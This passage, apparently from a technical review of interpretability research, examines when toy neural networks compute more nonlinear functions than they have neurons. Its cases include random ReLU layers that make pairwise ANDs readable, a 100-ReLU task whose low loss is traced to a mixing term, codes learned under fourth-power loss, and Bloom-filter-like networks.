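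| Case | More nonlinear functions than neurons | Fewer neurons than output features | Inputs, neurons and outputs all crowded | More computations than neurons, over several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value network | yes, if only the hidden ReLUs count | yes | no, the inputs and final outputs are axis-aligned | no, only one hidden layer |
| Universal AND, axis-aligned inputs | yes | yes | no, the inputs are axis-aligned | no, only one layer |
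| Universal AND, inputs in superposition | yes | yes | yes | only if later layers compute with the ANDs |
| Permutation of stored features | no, it is linear | yes | yes | no for one permutation, unclear for a chain |
| Random untrained layer | yes, if "readable" means "computed" | yes, on the same condition | yes, on the same condition, if the inputs are crowded | no, nothing uses the results |

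The absolute-value row describes networks such as the circular design, which computes 100 functions with 40 hidden neurons. The networks trained in 2022 may also belong there, depending on how many of their outputs are accurate enough, but Elhage and colleagues do not report that number.

Universal AND with stored inputs meets every definition based on a single layer. The permutation is harder to classify because it counts only if linear functions do. The random layer is also harder, since it is unclear whether a layer has computed everything that can be read from it.

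### Why a random layer makes every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. They assume independent, normally distributed weights, zero biases, and sparse, axis-aligned inputs. For a fixed number of active features, the width has to grow only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

The weights of f₁ and f₂ have the same sign in about half of the neurons and opposite signs in the rest. The readout for the AND of the two features subtracts the average activation of the opposite-sign neurons from that of the same-sign neurons and rescales the difference. The table gives the averages for weights with a standard deviation of 1 when no other feature is active.

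| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference | Rescaled readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1 |

If only f₁ is active, the weight of f₂ doesn't affect any neuron. Sorting the neurons by the sign of that weight therefore gives two groups with the same average, so the difference between them is zero. If both are active, the same-sign neurons with two positive weights average 1.60, and those with two negative weights return 0. Each kind makes up half of the same-sign group, so the group averages 0.80. In the opposite-sign neurons, the two weights partly cancel, so they average 0.33.

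Without the ReLU, the two groups would have the same average even with both features active, because positive and negative sums would cancel. A nonlinearity is therefore essential, but any reasonable one would do. The readout is also a product of the kind used in hyperdimensional computing. The signs of the neurons' weights for f₁ form a vector of 1s and −1s, as do the signs for f₂. Multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate gives the sign with which each neuron enters the readout.

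These are averages, and any particular layer deviates from them at random. With exactly two features active, the typical error is about 4.3/√d. An untrained random layer of 25,000 neurons should then make all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features (about 20 per neuron) readable to within 0.2, which is more accurate than any weighted sum of the inputs.

The short statement of the theorem covers all inputs with at most s active features, but its readout works only if the number of active features is nearly constant. If the readout returns 1 when only the two features of a pair are active, it returns about 0.52 when three more are active, however wide the layer is. The detailed version in the appendix, which also covers inputs in superposition, includes the necessary condition on the length of the input vector.

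### Readable is not the same as used

The random layer shows that being able to read a feature from a network does not prove that the network computes it for use. The layer's weights contain no information about which ANDs matter. "French and a question" is as readable as "French and a prime number", and later layers may not use either. If every readable AND counted as computed, the number of computed features would depend on the layer's width and how many ANDs the researcher tested, not on what the network has learned.

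This can happen with real probes. Hänni and colleagues mention a 2024 finding by Marks that linear probes on language models can read whether exactly one of two arbitrary concepts is present. It would be strange for a model to have learned all these combinations. A random layer offers a simpler explanation, because it makes both the original features and their ANDs readable, and a weighted sum of those gives "exactly one of the two". Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that even a direction that explains 80% of a concept's variance may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. They give the same warning about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

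Comparing a trained layer with a random one of the same width would show how much of a probe's success comes from width alone. But a better score for the trained layer would not show that the model uses the AND. That requires evidence about the model's later behaviour, as Shi and colleagues argue. An experimenter could change the AND's value in the activations while keeping the two original features fixed, then check whether the output changes as it should.

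However, when a definition requires the network to use the computed features, no measurement on one layer can show whether that layer qualifies, because use depends on the rest of the network. If someone keeps the random layer and trains a second layer that reads 50,000 of its ANDs, the network now uses features that the first layer computes, even though the first layer has not changed.

The theorem is also encouraging, because if random weights already make the ANDs available, training can benefit from shared neurons by strengthening the useful combinations, without first having to find a delicate arrangement. Adler and Shavit, who otherwise criticise this line of work, call the result "important and elegant" for this reason, and take it as a sign that such constructions may occur in real networks. However, the theorem gives no evidence that training keeps them.

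### Broad or strict?

The best argument for a broad definition is that sharing neurons is the new phenomenon, and one layer is enough to show it. Storage in superposition was already well understood when researchers began to ask whether a network could compute more functions than it has neurons. They can answer that question with a single layer whose inputs are axis-aligned. As the rewriting of universal AND showed, "axis-aligned" may only describe where someone has drawn the boundary of the layer. Adler and Shavit's lower bound also supports the broad definition. It holds whether or not the inputs or outputs are in superposition, so the limit on computing does not depend on the extra conditions in their definition.

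The argument for a strict definition is based on the concept's purpose, which is to help explain how language models compute. Most layers in these models receive features in superposition from an earlier layer and pass their results on. A method that works for one layer may fail when repeated, as happened when *Circuits in Superposition* estimated the noise correctly for one layer but not for several.

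A small experiment by Linsefors suggests the same. The theory of deep networks predicts that each circuit will connect to only a few neurons. Toy models with one computing layer did not learn such connections from clean inputs, but they did when Linsefors added noise to imitate the inputs a later layer would receive. The result is preliminary, and Linsefors thinks the models' squared-error loss was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition. If the result holds up, networks with one computing layer and clean inputs learn a different kind of solution from the one deep networks need.

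The strict definition is too narrow as a name for the phenomenon, because under it, universal AND on stored features doesn't count as computation in superposition until another layer is added. It is the right standard for claims about deep networks. The broad definition needs two restrictions. The functions must be nonlinear, which excludes permutations, and they must be specified before anyone looks for readouts. Otherwise, a random layer could be credited with every AND that a researcher thinks to test. A random layer can still qualify if it is wide enough for the specified list. It then does compute those functions with shared neurons, but this doesn't show whether a network uses them.

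## Which trained toy networks meet the definitions

Most of the networks that met the definitions above were designed by hand. Trained networks are harder to classify because nobody chose how they use their neurons, and a low loss can have causes other than computation in superposition. The best-studied case is a task in which 50 neurons must compute 100 ReLU functions. Researchers first took a low loss on this task as a sign of shared computation, then traced it to a side effect of the network's architecture, and later found a version in which training does produce shared computation.

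### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task to test a method that splits a network's weights into components, ideally one for each function the network computes.

Each of the 100 features x_i is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network stores x_i along a fixed random unit vector φ_i in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its output back to it. The dot product of the final stream with φ_i should equal x_i + ReLU(x_i). The stream already contains x_i, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x_i).

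Without sharing neurons between features, the network could give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its squared error is ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 over x from −1 to 1. Half the features are ignored, so the average loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, and many neurons contributed to each output.

Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but their experiments did not settle the question. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reused the network and still attributed its better loss to neurons that each serve several functions.

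### The mixing term in the target

The 100 directions are only almost perpendicular, so the stream does not return x exactly. If Φ is the matrix whose columns are the directions φ_i, reading the stored input back gives ΦᵀΦx. Bhagat and colleagues write this as x − Mx, where M = I − ΦᵀΦ and I is the identity matrix. To produce x + ReLU(x), the neurons must therefore supply

ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes every input into every other output, so the original network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on this altered target. Researchers can change or remove M.

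When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. To check whether mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean target. Its loss went straight back to 0.0833. They also varied the typical size of the entries in a random M, and the advantage grew until that size reached about 0.03, then shrank.

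A rough calculation gives a likely explanation of how an extra term can make the task easier. It sums the squared errors on all outputs when each feature is tested alone, once at 1 and once at −1. A network that computes half of the ReLUs and ignores the rest has a total of 50, which corresponds to the loss of 0.0833.

1. With one positive feature, a network without biases just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix A. The signal passes through 50 neurons, so A has rank at most 50.
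2. Without mixing, A should equal the identity, which stretches all directions by a factor of 1. A matrix of rank 50 misses at least 50 of the 100 directions, each at a cost of 1, so no network can score below 50.
3. With mixing, A should equal I + M. If M is random and symmetric with entries of about 0.03, I + M stretches some directions by as little as 0.4 and others by as much as 1.6. The network can drop the 50 weakest, which cost about 29 in total.
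4. With one negative feature, the correct output is no longer zero. A network that outputs nothing there pays another 9.

The total is 38 instead of 50, or a loss of 0.063. This is the best case, because step 4 holds only if the input weights are non-negative, and the calculation ignores that requirement. The calculated advantage is largest at entries of about 0.028, close to the observed 0.03. The calculation also fits the finding that the trained neurons read and write mostly within the 50 strongest directions. Each feature's own output would be about 63% of its correct value, and Bhagat and colleagues observed around 70%.

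Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical dot product of 0.032, so the original network had almost exactly the amount of mixing that helps most. This was partly because Braun and colleagues chose the network's size based on its performance. The trained network beat the baseline at 1,000 dimensions, and narrower streams gave worse results.

Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that 0.0833 was also the wrong baseline for the mixed target, because a network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the mixing would have a loss of about 0.117 on it. They built a better baseline by factorising M into two matrices, one of them non-negative, and using the factors as weights. Its loss was below 0.0833 for a range of mixing sizes but still higher than the trained network's, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without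 error bars. The result with M = 0 is still convincing because step 2 rules out any advantage when one feature is active at a time.

The solution the networks learned depended on how sparse the features were. Networks trained with each feature active on up to about 5% of inputs responded to all features similarly. When each feature was active on more than about 20% of inputs, the networks used one neuron for each of half the features and approximated the rest with a roughly constant offset.

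### Why squared error does not reward sharing

Suppose now that the target is clean and that a network spreads its 50 neurons evenly over all 100 features. When a feature is active alone at 1, its own output is a, called the slope, and the other 99 outputs receive small leaks. The cross-talk floor from the discussion of storage applies here, because the network acts as a matrix of rank 50 on such inputs. The leaks are at least about 0.1a in size on average. Over all 100 features, the squared errors then add up to at least

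100(1 − a)² + 100a².

The first term is the shortfall in the features' own outputs, and the second is the leaks. The sum is smallest at a = ½, where it is 50, the same as for ignoring half the features. Raising the slope above ½ makes the features' own outputs more accurate but increases the sum, which reaches 100 at a = 1, because the 9,900 small leaks of 0.1 add up.

The table compares the two strategies under squared error and under the fourth power of the error, assuming that all leaks are equally large.

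| | Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | Shared neurons, slope 0.5 | Shared neurons, slope 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 50 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

When errors are raised to the fourth power, small leaks add almost nothing to the loss, while a missing feature still adds 1. Any exponent above 2 has a similar effect. At 2.5, for example, the best shared code has a loss of about 18, while the network that ignores half of the features still has a loss of 50. This explains why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found shared solutions at every exponent they tried above 2.

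At exactly 2, sharing can at best match neglect, just as putting two features on one neuron gained nothing in the absolute-value network without an inhibiting neuron. The calculation does not explain why training ends in neglect when the two tie. That probably depends on inputs with several active features and on the path training takes, but a network that brings every feature close to full strength clearly does worse under squared error.

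Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in 400 small networks that varied in width, number of features and sparsity. The average squared cross-talk under the best linear readout was 1.0002 times the floor after training with fourth-power error, but 19 to 32 times the floor after training with squared error. The squared-error result is higher because a neglected feature has almost no direction of its own from which to read it.

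### The code that fourth-power training finds

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual path, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons without biases to minimize the fourth power of the error. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so two were active per input on average.

The resulting input weights are either large and positive, at about 0.34, or slightly negative, at about −0.02. Each feature has large weights to a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, that respond when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them, so the network in effect recovers each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

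Several results support this account:

- **Even errors.** The spread of errors across features (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.031, against 0.999 under squared error.
- **Baselines.** A network that computes half of the functions and ignores the rest had about 28 times the trained network's loss. Adding the best constant offset for the ignored features reduced this to 26 times. A random network had 56 times the loss.
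- **The swap test.** The researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. The strongest output was then the second feature for every pair with codewords of equal length.
- **Reconstruction.** They rebuilt the network from its codewords and only three numbers, one for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and one for the scale of the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

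The ratios of 26 and 28 compare fourth powers of the errors. Taking fourth roots shows that the trained network's errors are about 2.3 times smaller than the baselines', which is still a clear advantage.

The swap test is also easier to pass than it may seem, because the large weights are similar in size and swapped activations therefore look much like those the second feature would produce by itself. The test confirms that the choice of neurons identifies a feature, but it does not show how well the code works when several features are active. The reconstruction is better evidence because the rebuilt network has to handle the same mixture of inputs as the original.

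How a network's codewords overlap matters more than which codewords it uses. The researchers hand-designed codes that assigned five neurons to each feature and spread the features evenly over the neurons. The loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network when they also minimised the overlaps, and 1.67 times when they did not. No designed code matched the loss of the trained network, whose large weights vary from neuron to neuron. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation.

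The network returns only about 81% of a feature's correct value when the feature is active alone. Reducing every output also reduces the leaks, and the calculation behind the table predicts a similar slope of 0.82. But a slope of 0.81 implies a squared-error loss of at least 0.115 when one feature is active at a time, which is worse than the 0.0833 from ignoring half of the features. Bhagat and colleagues' definition requires a lower loss than that of a network computing 50 functions perfectly, so whether this network meets it depends on which loss is used. The reported spread of errors doesn't show this because it covers each feature only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out the leaks into inactive outputs.

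By the broad definition, the network computes in superposition because it computes 100 nonlinear functions, specified in advance, with 50 neurons and a linear readout. Shi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a limit on its error for every sparse input. Its inputs are also axis-aligned, and no later layer uses the results.

In an appendix, the researchers tested networks whose inputs had fewer dimensions than features. The spread of errors across features was 0.20 with 100 features in 50 input dimensions, and 0.06 with 1,000 features in 500 input dimensions and 500 neurons. Both values suggest sharing, but the researchers did not check whether these networks use the same kind of code.

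### A dense circuit for universal AND

A year earlier, Newgas trained networks on universal AND for *Compressed Computation*. In the main setting, 1,000 neurons had to make all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 axis-aligned features readable, with exactly three features active at a time.

Unlike most hand-designed solutions, the trained network connected every neuron to every input. It used only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. The AND of two features can be read by dividing the neurons into four classes according to their weights on those features. The table gives the activations for a bias of 0.05 when no other feature is active.

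| Active features | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. A third active feature adds noise to each neuron, but the readout reduces this noise by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

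Training produced this arrangement even when the network had enough neurons to give every AND its own. Newgas's explanation is that averaging over more neurons reduces noise and that weight decay favours spreading a computation over many small weights. However, the supporting error estimate relies on several approximations.

The circuit closely resembles the random layer that makes every AND readable. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, the readouts followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Training therefore contributed less than one might expect from the number of ANDs. The network still meets the broad definition if its errors are small enough, because all 4,950 functions were specified in advance.

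With ten or more active features, some networks with few neurons stopped computing ANDs and instead returned about 0.4 times the sum of the two features. Newgas weighted the training examples so that the three cases (neither, one or both features active) counted equally. Under that weighting, the best factor for a sum without a constant is exactly 0.4, so a readout could do the same without neurons.

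### Name pairs on two neurons

A network can memorise many facts without computing many features. Suppose it receives a first name and a last name and has to decide whether they belong to the same famous person. Give each first name a different positive score and the matching last name the same score with a minus sign, so that "Babe" gets 1, "Ruth" −1, "Peyton" 2 and "Manning" −2. If t is the sum of the two scores, the activations

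ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t)

are both zero for a correct pair, and exactly one is positive for any other. "Peyton Ruth", for example, gives t = 1. Two neurons can handle any number of pairs this way, provided that no name occurs in more than one.

In a 2026 experiment with eight athletes, training found this solution with two neurons of a slightly different type. With six ReLU neurons, it found a mixture in which some pairs of neurons worked by cancellation and others shared the athletes, with each neuron responding to several.

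The two-neuron network does not compute in superposition, because it has only one output feature, "this is a known pair". Its activations are the same for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, so no later layer could retrieve facts about either of them. The network stores the known pairs in the precision of the scores, which need more digits as the list grows. Counting the facts a network has learned therefore overstates how many features it computes.

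### Bloom filters

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network with one hidden ReLU layer on a different task. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens, and the output should give each of these tokens the same probability, whatever its weight in the sum. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

The trained network assigns each token a random-looking set of positions, much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of items by switching on a few positions for each one. To test whether an item is in the set, one checks whether all its positions are on. Every item in the set passes this test, but an item outside the set also passes if other items have switched on all its positions.

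The network's hidden layer turns the weighted sum into a nearly on-or-off signal at each position, and the output weights then check each token's positions. The pattern of large input weights exactly matched that of negative output weights. As expected, the rare errors occurred when the correct tokens covered all of a wrong token's positions. The wrong token then received a full share of the probability, while tokens with one position uncovered received much less.

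This is good evidence for the proposed code, because the code predicts which tokens the network will confuse. But Gibson considers the explanation incomplete, because it underestimates how evenly the network divides the probability. The standard of success also differs from that of the networks with 100 ReLUs. Here, an occasional large error is acceptable if the other outputs are near-perfect, whereas fourth-power training favors many small errors over a few large ones.

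### A test for shared computation

These cases suggest four checks before anyone concludes that a trained network computes in superposition:

1. The target should contain only the intended nonlinear functions.
2. The network should beat the best network that does not share neurons, including one that uses offsets or weighted sums for the functions it does not compute.
3. The error should be acceptable for each function separately, including on inputs where the correct output is zero.
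4. Changing the activations or weights that supposedly carry one function should change that function as predicted and leave the others mostly alone.

| Network | Clean target | Better than without sharing | Error for each function | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs with residual stream, squared error | no | only because of the mixing | similar for all, at about 70% strength | passed |
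| 100 ReLUs, fourth-power error | yes | yes | similar for all, at about 81% strength | passed |
| Universal AND in *Compressed Computation* | yes | not tested | average only | not tested |
| Bloom-filter network | yes | not tested | rare but large errors | not tested |
| Absolute-value networks of 2022 | yes | not tested | not given for every output | not tested |

The first row shows why the target has to come first. The original network treated all features alike and also passed an intervention test. Braun and colleagues split its weights into components that each handled one function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output when those for the active features were kept, but the error rose sharply when those were removed too. These results would not have revealed that the network's advantage over the baseline came from the mixing.

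Researchers skip the second check most often, but a trained network's error means little until it is compared with the error achievable without any neurons. For universal AND, the best weighted sum of two features and a constant has a typical error of 0.24 under Newgas's weighting.

### Was there no trained example before 2026?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that before Gibson's work, no toy models acquired computation in superposition through training rather than by design. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that there are "few" such models. The absolute-value networks of 2022 seem to contradict the stronger claim, since training led 40 neurons to share 100 features. Shi and colleagues list these networks among the trained examples.

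Whether the claim holds depends on the definition:

- If sharing neurons to compute nonlinear functions is enough, the claim is false. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim would have to count the networks from 2022, and also the layer of 16 neurons that Adler and colleagues trained on eight ANDs in 2025.
- If a layer must compute more functions than it has neurons, the eight ANDs no longer count. The networks from 2022 count only if enough of their outputs are accurate and one disregards the ReLUs on the outputs. Newgas's network, with 4,950 ANDs and 1,000 neurons, is a stronger counterexample from 2025, although much of its success would be available with random weights.
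- If the network must also have a lower loss than one that computes as many functions as it has neurons and ignores the rest, nobody had shown this on a clean target before 2026.
- If the inputs must be in superposition and later layers must compute with the results, the claim is still true of the earlier networks, but the network with 100 ReLUs and fourth-power error does not qualify either.

Newgas would not count the universal AND network as computation in superposition, because *Compressed Computation* reserves that term for computation on features that are already in superposition. It uses "compressed computation" for computation with a shortage of neurons, but Braun and colleagues had introduced "compressed computation" because they had doubts about sparsity.

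The third reading is the most favourable one that still makes the claim informative. On this reading, the 2026 work was the first to measure an advantage from sharing neurons on a clean target, but the 2022 experiments were still the first to show trained neurons sharing a nonlinear computation.
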